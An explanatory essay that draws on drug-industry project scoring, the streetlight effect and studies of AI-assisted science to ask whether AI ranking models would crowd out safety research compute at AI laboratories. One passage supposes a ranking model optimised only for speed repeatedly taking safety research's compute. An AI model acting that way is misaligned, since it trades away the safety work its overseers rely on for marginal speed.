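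Chief executives also have reasons not to cut research. In Edmans and colleagues' data, the average executive held about seven times as much unvested equity as vested in a typical quarter, and would lose money if the cuts damaged the company. A ranking model has no such stake, but it is easier to test, because a laboratory can give it the same proposals a thousand times with different instructions.

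Delay probably matters less in AI research than in medicine. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting 18 years for a result reduces its value by 82%, while waiting six months reduces it by only 5%, so discounting alone gives a laboratory little reason to reject a six-month safety experiment. AI laboratories also don't face the same patent deadline. However, a slow result can lose value if a new model replaces the one it concerns, and competition with other laboratories makes managers less willing to wait. A ranking model might still reject the experiment because its records contain few results that took so long.

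The shifts in the company studies were fairly modest. Vesting shares slowed investment growth by an amount equal to 11% of the average investment rate. In the cancer data, companies ran about 23% fewer trials at the higher survival rate than if they had responded to delay as public funders did. A 23% cut would reduce a laboratory's safety research from 17% of its research compute to about 13%. In the worked example, by contrast, safety research made up half of the 1,000 proposals but received only 5% of the places. A shift that large would require a laboratory to follow its ranking much more strictly than these companies followed any single measure.

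## What scoring tools and data have done to the choice of projects

A company that scores its research projects comes closer to strictly following a single measure, because the score can decide which projects get money. Many drug companies and manufacturers score projects. Economists have also studied how researchers choose projects when they have data on earlier ones.

### Three ways to score a project

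Net present value (NPV) compares what a project costs with what it should eventually earn, after allowing for risk and delay. For a project that costs C today and has a chance p of earning V after t years,

NPV = p × V ÷ (1 + d)^t − C

where d is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company could get elsewhere. A company normally funds a project only if its NPV is positive.

Suppose a drug company uses a discount rate of 10% and is considering two projects that would each cost $10 million. The figures are invented.

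| | Improved tablet | New type of drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 10% |
| Earnings if it succeeds | $15 million | $300 million |
| Expected earnings | $12 million | $30 million |
| Wait | 1 year | 12 years |
| Expected earnings after discounting | $10.9 million | $9.6 million |
| NPV | +$0.9 million | −$0.4 million |

The new type of drug is expected to earn two and a half times as much as the improved tablet, but the company turns it down because discounting those earnings over twelve years reduces their value by 68%.

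The decision also depends on a guess about the chance of success. If it were 11% instead of 10%, the NPV would be +$0.5 million, and nobody can tell those two chances apart twelve years ahead. If managers raised the discount rate to 15% because the project is risky, the NPV would fall to −$4.4 million, although the 10% chance already accounts for the risk. Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca's head of early drug development, recalled a former chief executive's remark that NPVs "are always wrong", according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*.

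An AI laboratory would find it at least as hard to estimate the probability that a new theory of why models deceive people will produce useful results.

A weighted scorecard rates projects in marks instead of money. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* sets one out for drugs that act on a large family of cell receptors. A reviewer gives the project 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of five criteria, which are weighted 25%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 15%, so full marks total 100. A project advances if it scores at least 75, advances conditionally if it scores 60 to 74, and stops for more work if it scores less. A project with 0 on the fourth criterion and full marks on the rest would still reach 75. A separate rule prevents this by stopping any project with a 0 on certain criteria. A new idea with partial evidence for everything could easily get 1 mark on each criterion, for a total of 50, and would also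 stop.

Companies can also approve a project one stage at a time. A new drug goes through three phases of clinical trials, and the company decides after each phase whether to pay for the next. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II, 29% of those moved to Phase III, and 58% of those reached an application for approval, which usually succeeded. Out of 100 drugs that started Phase I, about 15 reached Phase III and 8 won approval.

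### Companies that rely on financial scores

Financial methods such as net present value are the most popular way to choose new products, and they dominate the decision, according to a survey by Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt. The best-performing businesses put less weight on these methods than other businesses did, gave more weight to strategy, and were more likely to use several methods.

In a 2001 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared the methods on six measures of how well a company's set of projects performed. Financial methods were the most rigorous but did worst overall. The best-performing companies relied more on scorecards and strategic methods. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt describe one strategic method, called "strategic buckets", in *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*. Managers first divide the budget into buckets, one for each kind of project, and projects then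 compete only within their own bucket.

These surveys can't show that financial scoring caused the worse results. A company with weak products may be short of money and therefore insist on strict financial checks. The surveys also concern new products, which are usually closer to market than research is. Still, they give a laboratory little reason to think that the most exact-looking score will produce the best set of projects.

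Companies also rate their own choices poorly. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023) reports that members of an industry association for research managers rated their ability to pick the right projects and fund them properly at 4 out of 10. About 60% of the products that companies approve for launch succeed, but only about 25% of those they approve for development do.

### AstraZeneca's target for drug candidates

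AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, used to judge its research teams by how many compounds they had in testing. In 2014 some of its researchers published a frank review of its projects from 2005 to 2010, which Krol (2014) summarises in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*. An unusually large number of the company's drugs had passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, but a disproportionate number had then failed in Phase II, which begins to test whether a drug works.

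Many AstraZeneca teams lacked good reason to expect their drugs to work. In 40% of the projects that the company closed because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target (the molecule in the body it acts on) to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Projects whose targets had a known genetic link to the disease did better, with only 27% of their Phase II trials failing.

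The targets also encouraged teams to pad their numbers with back-up molecules, put forward in case the main candidate failed. Pangalos said these made up about half of the molecules in clinical development. Krol reports that back-ups were often minor variations on the main candidate, with no reason to expect different results. One project had seven back-ups, and all of them failed because of the same toxic effect. Pangalos told an industry conference that in 2010 AstraZeneca was among the leaders for drugs entering clinical trials but among the worst for drugs launched.

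In 2011 AstraZeneca began to replace these targets with what it calls the 5R framework. AstraZeneca (2021) defines the five parts as follows:

- **Right target:** the target has a strong link to the disease.
- **Right tissue:** enough of the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there.
- **Right safety:** researchers establish safety as far as they can before clinical trials begin.
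- **Right patient:** the company develops the drug for the people most likely to benefit.
- **Right commercial:** the drug offers something distinctive, given how many patients there are and what they lack.

Teams now had to explain why a drug should work against a disease, instead of showing how many drugs they had. The share of AstraZeneca's candidates that made it from preclinical selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to the company.

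### Why the success rate may have risen

Dropping the back-ups could explain part of the improvement. Suppose 4 out of 100 candidates succeed, and 50 are back-ups, none of which succeeds. If the company stops making back-ups, its success rate doubles to 8%, but it has no more successful drugs than before. Something else would have to explain the rise from 8% to 19%.

Other changes at AstraZeneca may also have affected its results. Pascal Soriot became chief executive in 2012, cut research further and concentrated it on areas where he thought the company could compete. Precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to respond, grew from 10% of the company's pipeline in 2009 to 90% by 2021. The framework partly caused this growth, since "right patient" is one of its five parts, but better genetic tests would have encouraged it anyway. *Six decades of evidence*, which is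 about the value of animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed many things at once, so the company's figures can't isolate the contribution of animal tests. The same problem applies to measuring the framework's effect.

AstraZeneca's earlier success rate was also below the industry average, and companies often recover somewhat after an unusually bad run, whatever they do. Each period is also short compared with the 8 to 10 years that Schuhmacher and colleagues estimate a drug takes from its first human trial to approval, so a rate for 2012–2016 probably combines the results of different drugs at different stages.

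Figures compiled independently of the company don't settle the question. Between 2006 and 2022, AstraZeneca won 17 approvals for the 129 drugs it tested in people, or 13.2%, while the average for 18 large companies was 14.3%. The 13.2% combines the years before and after the change and measures success from Phase I to approval, so it isn't comparable with the 4% and 19%. It does suggest that AstraZeneca's success rate was close to average over the whole period.

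BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) raises a different objection, that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. New biology, where nobody yet has strong evidence for a target, would be a harder test of the framework. In safety research, a laboratory that asked for strong prior evidence would similarly favour the questions people already know how to study.

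The evidence against the old targets is much stronger than the evidence for the new framework. AstraZeneca's researchers traced specific bad decisions to counting molecules, but the later rise in the success rate could have several causes.

### Panels, analytics and unfamiliar projects

People who choose projects by discussion also have biases. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied all 556 research proposals that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Panels of senior managers and engineers decided how much of the requested money to give each proposal. They fully funded 43% of the proposals and gave 22% nothing.

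To measure novelty, Criscuolo and colleagues took the pairs of technical terms in each proposal and calculated what proportion had never appeared together in the company's directory of staff skills. In their statistical model, a novelty score of n changes the share of funding by

2.21n − 4.31n²

so funding rises until n reaches about 0.26 and then falls. About 39% of proposals were beyond that point. The penalty was modest for most of them. A proposal with a score of 0.38, higher than about 90% of the others, would lose at most 7 percentage points of its funding compared with one at the peak.

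Panels considered 44 proposals per meeting on average, and sometimes as many as 118. Those with more to read were less willing to fund novel projects, while those whose members had more varied expertise were more willing. In the panel that handled nearly half of the proposals, novel ones did worse later in a meeting. The study measured funding but not results, so the panels may have been right to reject some of the most novel ideas.

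A ranking model could help with the first problem, because it can assess the hundredth proposal as thoroughly as the first. It would probably make the second problem worse if the laboratory used several copies of one model instead of a varied panel.

Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020), in *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, surveyed 331 firms about their practices and examined patents from more than 2,000 publicly traded firms to see what companies do with better data. Skill at data analysis was more common, and worth more, in firms that improved their processes or combined diverse existing technologies than in firms that concentrated on entirely new technologies.

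The pattern makes sense, since a firm improving a process has records of how that process has performed, while a new technology has none. A ranking model would likewise help an AI laboratory more with refining its existing methods than with new questions. But firms that already preferred improvement may also have been more likely to hire analysts, so analytics may not have changed their choice of projects.

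### The streetlight effect

Under AstraZeneca's framework, teams should look for targets with strong evidence behind them. This is sensible for a single drug, but if every researcher follows the same early evidence, nobody may look anywhere else. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the parable of someone who searches only where there is light.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate data can leave a group worse off. In one example, five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth and can switch to the best one. Several people can choose the same project without reducing its value.

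If nobody knows at the start what any project is worth, the five people try different projects and earn an average of 14.6 each over the two rounds. If everyone instead learns in advance that one project is worth 6, they all choose it both times and earn 12 each. An unknown project is worth only 3.6 on average, so trying one would mean giving up 2.4 in the first round. The 20% chance of finding the project worth 15, and so gaining 9 in the second round, is worth only 1.8.

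But each person who explores also helps the other four. A 20% chance of gaining 9 is worth 1.8 to each person, so the first exploration is worth 9 to the group, against a loss of only 2.4. If four people had explored and one had taken the known project, they would have earned 15.4 each on average, more than without the data. The data did harm only because each person ignored what the others would learn.

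An AI laboratory should be able to avoid this, because it benefits from whatever any of its teams discovers. But a ranking model that scored each experiment only by its expected result would put the known project first every time, just as the five people did. The laboratory would also have to count what each experiment could teach its other teams. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' agents used the same technique against sycophancy, which may have been because of this problem or because the technique was the best one.

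Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the theory on 180 people, who played a similar game in groups of five, searching for gems hidden in mountains. When players knew the location of a middling gem, they explored far fewer of the other mountains. Groups earned about 5% less than when players knew nothing, and were 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem. Learning the location of a poor gem made no significant difference, while learning the location of the best one helped a lot.

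They then looked for the effect in research on the genes behind several thousand diseases. One example is Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to one gene, and much of the later work focused on it. Researchers didn't identify the gene that actually causes the disease until 1999.

Hoelzemann and colleagues compared diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000 with diseases for which they had found only weak candidates. In a simple comparison that allowed for the type of disease and the amount of research, diseases with a moderately promising gene were 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough. The main estimate is that a breakthrough was 16 points less likely and was delayed by 2.8 years.

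When early research on a disease finds only a moderately promising gene, the disease may have no better one. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, and still found that breakthroughs took longer where the early lead was moderately promising. They also used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene sooner if laboratory mice have a version of it, so some early findings depend on which genes were convenient to study. This second method assumes that the mix of genes with mouse versions affects breakthroughs only through what scientists found early, which is hard to verify.

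Competition weakened the effect. In the game, the effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain. Among the diseases, an early middling lead cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points where few scientists worked, but made no significant difference where many did. This complicates the race argument, because rivalry that leads laboratories to neglect safety research could also discourage them from all pursuing the same idea.

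### AI tools and the range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI do better as individuals but study a narrower range of topics as a group (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, 2026). They used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to Physics World, the papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and came from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, medicine and materials science.

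The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

The figures for individual scientists probably overstate how much AI helps them, because productive scientists with large groups may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing of topics is harder to explain that way. For most of these 45 years, scientists used AI to analyse data, so they may have moved towards questions with enough data to analyse. The narrowing therefore needn't mean that AI gave bad advice on topics. The fall of under 5% is also far smaller than the loss of variety He and colleagues saw when agents made every choice themselves.

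Broader data can have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, covered proteins that nobody had examined experimentally. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have so far found no such shift in early drug development. The contrast with the gene study suggests that the effect depends on whether the data cover the neglected options. An AI laboratory's archive contains few safety results, so it is more like the gene data than like AlphaFold's predictions.

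Drug companies have begun to use AI in choosing what to research. In 2021 AstraZeneca wrote that it was building AI into all its research and development, from identifying targets to early clinical trials, hoping to raise its success rate and save time. The earlier rise in that rate from 4% to 19% can't be used to judge whether this works, since the later figure covers 2012–2016.

### Ending failing projects sooner

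Scores can help a company stop a bad project before it becomes expensive. Drug companies call this "failing early", as *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* explains. A company estimates each project's chance of success, compares the projects, and slows or stops the riskiest. It counts it as a success if researchers discover a fatal flaw before an expensive Phase III trial.

AstraZeneca seems to have benefited in this way. Krol reports that its early portfolio was much smaller in 2014 than in 2011. Its success rate had fallen in Phase I and risen in Phase II, as one would expect if the company was dropping weak drugs sooner. But its researchers thought it was too early to see tangible benefits for the pipeline.

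Stopping early could even give the new type of drug a positive NPV. Its NPV of −$0.4 million assumed that the company would spend the whole $10 million whatever happened. Suppose the company instead spends $2 million on a one-year study, and the other $8 million only if the result is good. The study passes every drug that would eventually succeed and one in nine of those that would fail, so there is a 20% chance of spending the $8 million. The expected cost drops from $10 million to about $3.5 million after discounting. The expected earnings are unchanged, so the NPV rises to +$6.1 million.

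Even if the first study passed only a third of the drugs that would have worked, the NPV would still be slightly positive, at +$0.2 million. But the company would have abandoned the other two-thirds, probably without ever finding out that they would have worked.

An AI laboratory's pilot runs can save compute in the same way, with the same risk of abandoning good ideas.

Pharmaphorum reports that AstraZeneca had written off the cancer drug olaparib as a failure, but revived it at the insistence of its scientists, who had found that it could help patients with a particular genetic mutation.

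## Whether safety research would really lose compute

If a drug company's scoring tool is biased against one kind of project, the company will normally end up spending less on it. In an AI laboratory with the same bias, safety research might still have more chips than it had a year earlier, even with a smaller share of the total, because laboratories are adding compute so quickly.

### Share, amount and knowledge

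Crowding out means that one kind of work loses resources to another. Safety research could get a smaller share of the laboratory's compute, or fewer chip-hours in total. It could also fall behind without losing either, if capability researchers make models more powerful faster than anyone learns to control them.

Suppose a laboratory's research compute doubles in six months, from 100 units to 200, and safety research starts with 6 of the 100. The table shows how much compute safety research has after six months, depending on its share of the total by then.

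| Safety's share of research compute | Safety compute | Capability compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 units | 188 units |
| 4% | 8 units | 192 units |
| 3% | 6 units | 194 units |
| 2% | 4 units | 196 units |

If a lab's total number of chips doubles while the share for safety research falls from 6% to 3%, safety researchers have as many chips as before. If the share falls only to 4%, they have a third more. OpenAI's 20% pledge would also have shrunk as a share of the company's compute as the total grew.

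Josh You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, so doubling every six months is close to its recent pace. Growth that fast can hide a biased ranking. If a ranking model cut safety's share of compute by 23%, the estimated shortfall in drug companies' slow cancer trials, safety research would return to its original number of chip-hours in about ten weeks. Recovery would take about 20 months if the cut were 90%, as in the worked example, where safety fell from half of the proposals to 5% of the places.

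This only works while compute grows fast enough to offset safety's smaller share. If compute doubled every two years instead, halving safety's share over six months would cut safety compute by about 40%.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excluded projects that advanced safety and capability equally. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, Anthropic's share would be at most 6%.

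Because the share is so small, classifying borderline projects differently can change it a lot. If a tenth of the compute that Anthropic classed as capability work went to projects that helped safety and capabilities equally, counting half of that tenth as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to nearly 11%.

The choice of week matters too. Suppose a large training run used half of the research compute that week. If Anthropic had used those chips to serve customers once the run ended, safety's share of research compute would have doubled to 12% without safety researchers gaining any chips. One week also can't show the trend that the pessimists predict.

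According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's effort. Ten people studying a small model might use less compute in a month than one engineer uses in a day on a large one. This makes the 6% harder to interpret in either direction, because the company hasn't published a matching figure for staff.

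News reports disagree about what the 12% that Anthropic published alongside the 6% measures. Reuters took it to be the share of compute for AI-run research that goes to safety. EconoTimes took it to be the share of all research compute that goes to AI-run research. If EconoTimes is right, the figures give no reason to think that safety gets a larger share of compute in AI-run research than in other research.

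Six per cent of a laboratory's research compute can still be a large amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier laboratory spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. If the proportion at Anthropic was 73%, and all of it was research, 6% of that would have been about $440 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than You's estimate of the company's total compute spending in 2023. The $440 million is a rough guess and probably too high, but even if the true figure were a third of that, Anthropic's safety researchers would very likely have far more compute than they had three years ago, whatever has happened to their share.

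### Other laboratories

No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of how much compute these three, Anthropic and SpaceXAI use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but those categories don't separate out safety research. The 1–2% that reporters gave for OpenAI covered only its superalignment team, which no longer exists.

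Publications offer an indirect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies the laboratories' papers and blog posts by topic and finds a clear downward trend in the share of Anthropic's output that concerns safety. It also suggests that the cause may be harmless, since the people who build products such as Claude Code may have started publishing more. Published work is a poor guide to compute anyway, because a company may keep its most compute-intensive capability research secret.

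METR's 11-week outside assessment was supposed to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 6% figure therefore still depends on Anthropic's own classification, though this doesn't mean that the true share was lower.

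### How much faster capability research has become

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that while METR was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. We would need to know how fast safety and capabilities research are each moving to tell whether safety is falling behind.

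METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the best public estimate of how much capability progress has sped up. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

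METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, among other things. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

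Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. Under the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double software progress if their compute stays the same. If the company also doubles their compute, they only need to become twice as productive. AI then deserves 55% of the credit and research compute 45%, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

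The objection assumes that extra chips cost the company no more than the ones it already has, which is probably wrong because it may have to take them from customers or from training. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Part of the dispute may be about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, it would be equally reasonable for METR to credit the results to AI and for Tadepalli to credit them to the chips.

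The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The pace of frontier progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain from that technique, a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But Anthropic's late start with the technique better explains why the pace changed than how much of today's pace depends on AI, and the evidence on that second question is largely redacted.

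### Why the cause matters for safety research

AI labour is available to every researcher in the company, while extra compute helps only the teams that get it. Safety research is therefore more likely to have kept up if AI labour caused the acceleration than if extra compute did.

Suppose software progress has doubled, and safety research depends on labour and compute with the exponents invented earlier, 0.8 and 0.2. If the company left research compute unchanged and AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, safety research with the same AI help would move 2.7 times as fast and would gain on capability research. If AI only doubled productivity and the company doubled the compute of its capability teams but not its safety teams, safety research would move 1.7 times as fast and would fall behind capability research, even though its compute had not been cut.

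The first case assumes that AI helps safety researchers as much as their colleagues, but the productivity figures don't separate the two groups. Cotra calculates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

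If research compute has also grown faster than before, as Tadepalli argues, the gain needed is smaller. Either way, safety researchers whose work involves more judgement and less code would find it hard to match a gain of that size among capability researchers.

### Measuring safety progress

Safety research doesn't seem to have an equivalent of AECI. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing danger. Researchers can measure progress on particular problems, as Chen and colleagues did with an automated safety audit. But nobody knows how much a better audit score lowers the chance of catastrophe, so researchers can't tell whether the improvement offsets a month of faster capability research.

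Gan shows how much depends on the unknown productivity of safety research. In the scenario, a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1%, and without any safety research the most capable model would pose 57 times that risk. Researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times to comply. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all of a laboratory's compute going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. If safety research were half as productive, the task would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 the scenario allows for all of development. Existing measurements are consistent with both levels of productivity.

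A company can write a rule based on the speed of capability research, but a rule that took effect when safety research became too slow would need a measure that nobody has. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the company crosses a threshold if capability progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a separate early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

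### What a small change in the split does

Gan's paper on compute allocation avoids part of this problem by calculating how much capability research loses to safety research. In its model, one laboratory divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, with assumed starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. The safety share equals about 9% of research compute, somewhat more than the 6% that Anthropic reported. Like Gan's model of three competing laboratories, this one covers 18 months of full-speed development.

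The speed of capability research at any moment is

pace = productivity of the current model × √(compute for capability research)

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Total compute doubles every six months, and better models make research more productive, so the pace keeps rising.

Moving five points from capability research to safety research doubles safety compute and cuts capability research from 50% to 45%. Since √(45 ÷ 50) is 0.95, capabilities advance about 5% more slowly. Halving safety research instead raises capability research to 52.5%, and √(52.5 ÷ 50) is 1.025, so capabilities advance only 2.5% faster. The table shows other splits, with customers' share fixed at 45%. Its last column follows from the paper's equations and allows for growing compute.

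| Capability research | Safety research | Safety compute | Change in pace | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | None | 4.9% faster | 17.5 months |
| 52.5% | 2.5% | Half | 2.5% faster | 17.7 months |
| 50% | 5% | Unchanged | None | 18 months |
| 45% | 10% | Double | 5.1% slower | 18.6 months |
| 35% | 20% | Four times | 16% slower | 20.1 months |

Moving compute between capability and safety research affects safety research more, because capability research starts with ten times as much. Five percentage points of the laboratory's compute is a tenth of capability research's share and all of safety research's. A laboratory that halved its safety research would finish a year and a half of work about eight days earlier.

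A ranking model optimized only for speed would still make that trade. It would then take the other half of safety's compute to save another eight days, because its objective has no penalty for doing so. A person who cared even a little about safety would probably refuse. The danger is therefore greatest when the ranking model's objective leaves out safety, and it can arise even if nobody thinks the time saved is worth much.

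The square root is a modelling choice, but the result doesn't depend much on it. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45, the five-point move slows capability research by 4.6%, and halving safety research speeds capability research up by 2.2%. Even if the pace of research rose in direct proportion to compute, the figures would be only 10% and 5%.

### Compute from customers

Safety research also competes with customers for compute, and in Gan's starting split customers get nine times as much. A regulator, or the laboratory itself, could move some of the customers' share to safety research without slowing capability research.

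In one of Gan's calculations, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, and the laboratory does more of the extra safety research early on, so that what it learns protects against more of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. As in Gan's race model, these percentages depend on scenario assumptions, so the comparison between ways of finding compute for safety research is more informative than the level of risk.

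Taking compute from capability research gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also lengthens the time people live with models that are already dangerous and delays the point at which capability research ends and releases its chips. Gan finds that customers are the better source of compute if they would get more than about 63.5% of it after capability research ends, and that capability research is the better source otherwise. Even if customers could use every chip it released, capability research is also the better source at a laboratory that already spends as much on research as the one whose accounts show 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

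A ranking model that only orders research proposals would leave this option out. It can give a safety project more chips only by taking them from another project in the queue, so its list could make it look as if safety and capability research can only get compute from each other, even where the laboratory has other compute to spare.

### Whether the share or the amount matters

In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows faster when safety research gets a larger share of compute, regardless of how much compute that share provides. If the share halves while total compute doubles, safety researchers have as much compute as before but learn more slowly.

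This makes sense if safety researchers have to test their methods on the newest models. Suppose one experiment takes 1% of the compute needed to train the latest flagship model, and each flagship takes twice as much compute as the one before. A safety team with a fixed number of chips that can run 20 such experiments on one generation can run 10 on the next and 5 on the one after. To keep running 20, its compute has to grow as fast as the laboratory's.

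The argument that safety research would lose compute is weaker if small models are good enough for its experiments. Carlsmith and Anthropic both think that safety research often needs relatively little compute. If a team always experiments on a model with four billion parameters, a chip-hour is just as useful to it after the lab's flagship model doubles in size. It is probably more useful, because better AI assistants help the team design its experiments.

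Evidence from Anthropic's automated projects is mixed on whether safety research can rely on small models. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over from a small model to larger ones, but the supervision method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear improvement. Work on deception or long-running tasks may need large models from the start, because small ones can't do the things that worry researchers.

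A laboratory's safety research probably includes both kinds of work, so growth in compute would make up for a biased ranking in only some projects. A 23% cut in safety's share would delay projects that can use small models by about ten weeks. Projects that need the newest models would run 23% fewer experiments on every generation for as long as the bias lasted.

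## Ways to protect safety research, and their weaknesses

A laboratory can protect safety research from a biased ranking without knowing what caused the bias. The most direct way is to keep safety proposals out of the shared queue.

### Setting compute aside

If a laboratory reserves a budget for safety research, safety proposals compete only with one another, so a model that scores them all too low can't reduce the number that go ahead. Cooper and colleagues describe the same approach for new products, which they call "strategic buckets".

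People who want such a budget disagree about its size. Gan cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for capability research, so safety would get 83% of research compute, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported. The group wants to slow AI development, and a split this extreme would do so.

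The customer minimum also stops laboratories from taking compute from customers to expand capability research. Gan's three competing laboratories did this when they had to spend 25% of their compute on safety, but they couldn't have if 70% had to go to customers.

A laboratory would lose little by setting a more modest budget. In the worked example, 500 capability proposals and 500 safety proposals compete for 100 places, and safety proposals rank high enough to get 5 of them. The table shows the results of a single round in which the laboratory reserves more places for safety research and fills them with the highest-ranked safety proposals.

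| Places reserved for safety research | Fall in the average true value of all experiments |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 33 | 6% |
| 50 | 14% |

Giving the first few places to safety proposals sacrifices almost nothing, because their estimates are only slightly below those of the capability proposals they displace. Gan estimates that doubling safety compute slows capability research by about 5%, which also suggests that the loss is small.

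The best objection is that a company can meet the target by relabelling. A laboratory that spends 6% of its research compute on safety and has to reach 20% could get there by reclassifying as safety about one in seven of the chip-hours it spends on capability research. This needn't be dishonest, since teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful to customers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them because the company knows much more about its own research.

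Its answer is to make companies publish what they do with the safety compute, including the code, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The minimum would start at around 5% of all compute, low enough to be tolerable even if the company spent all of it on capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the arrangement worked. But a company that has to publish its safety experiments may not want to run them on its latest production code, which would most hurt the safety projects that most need the newest models.

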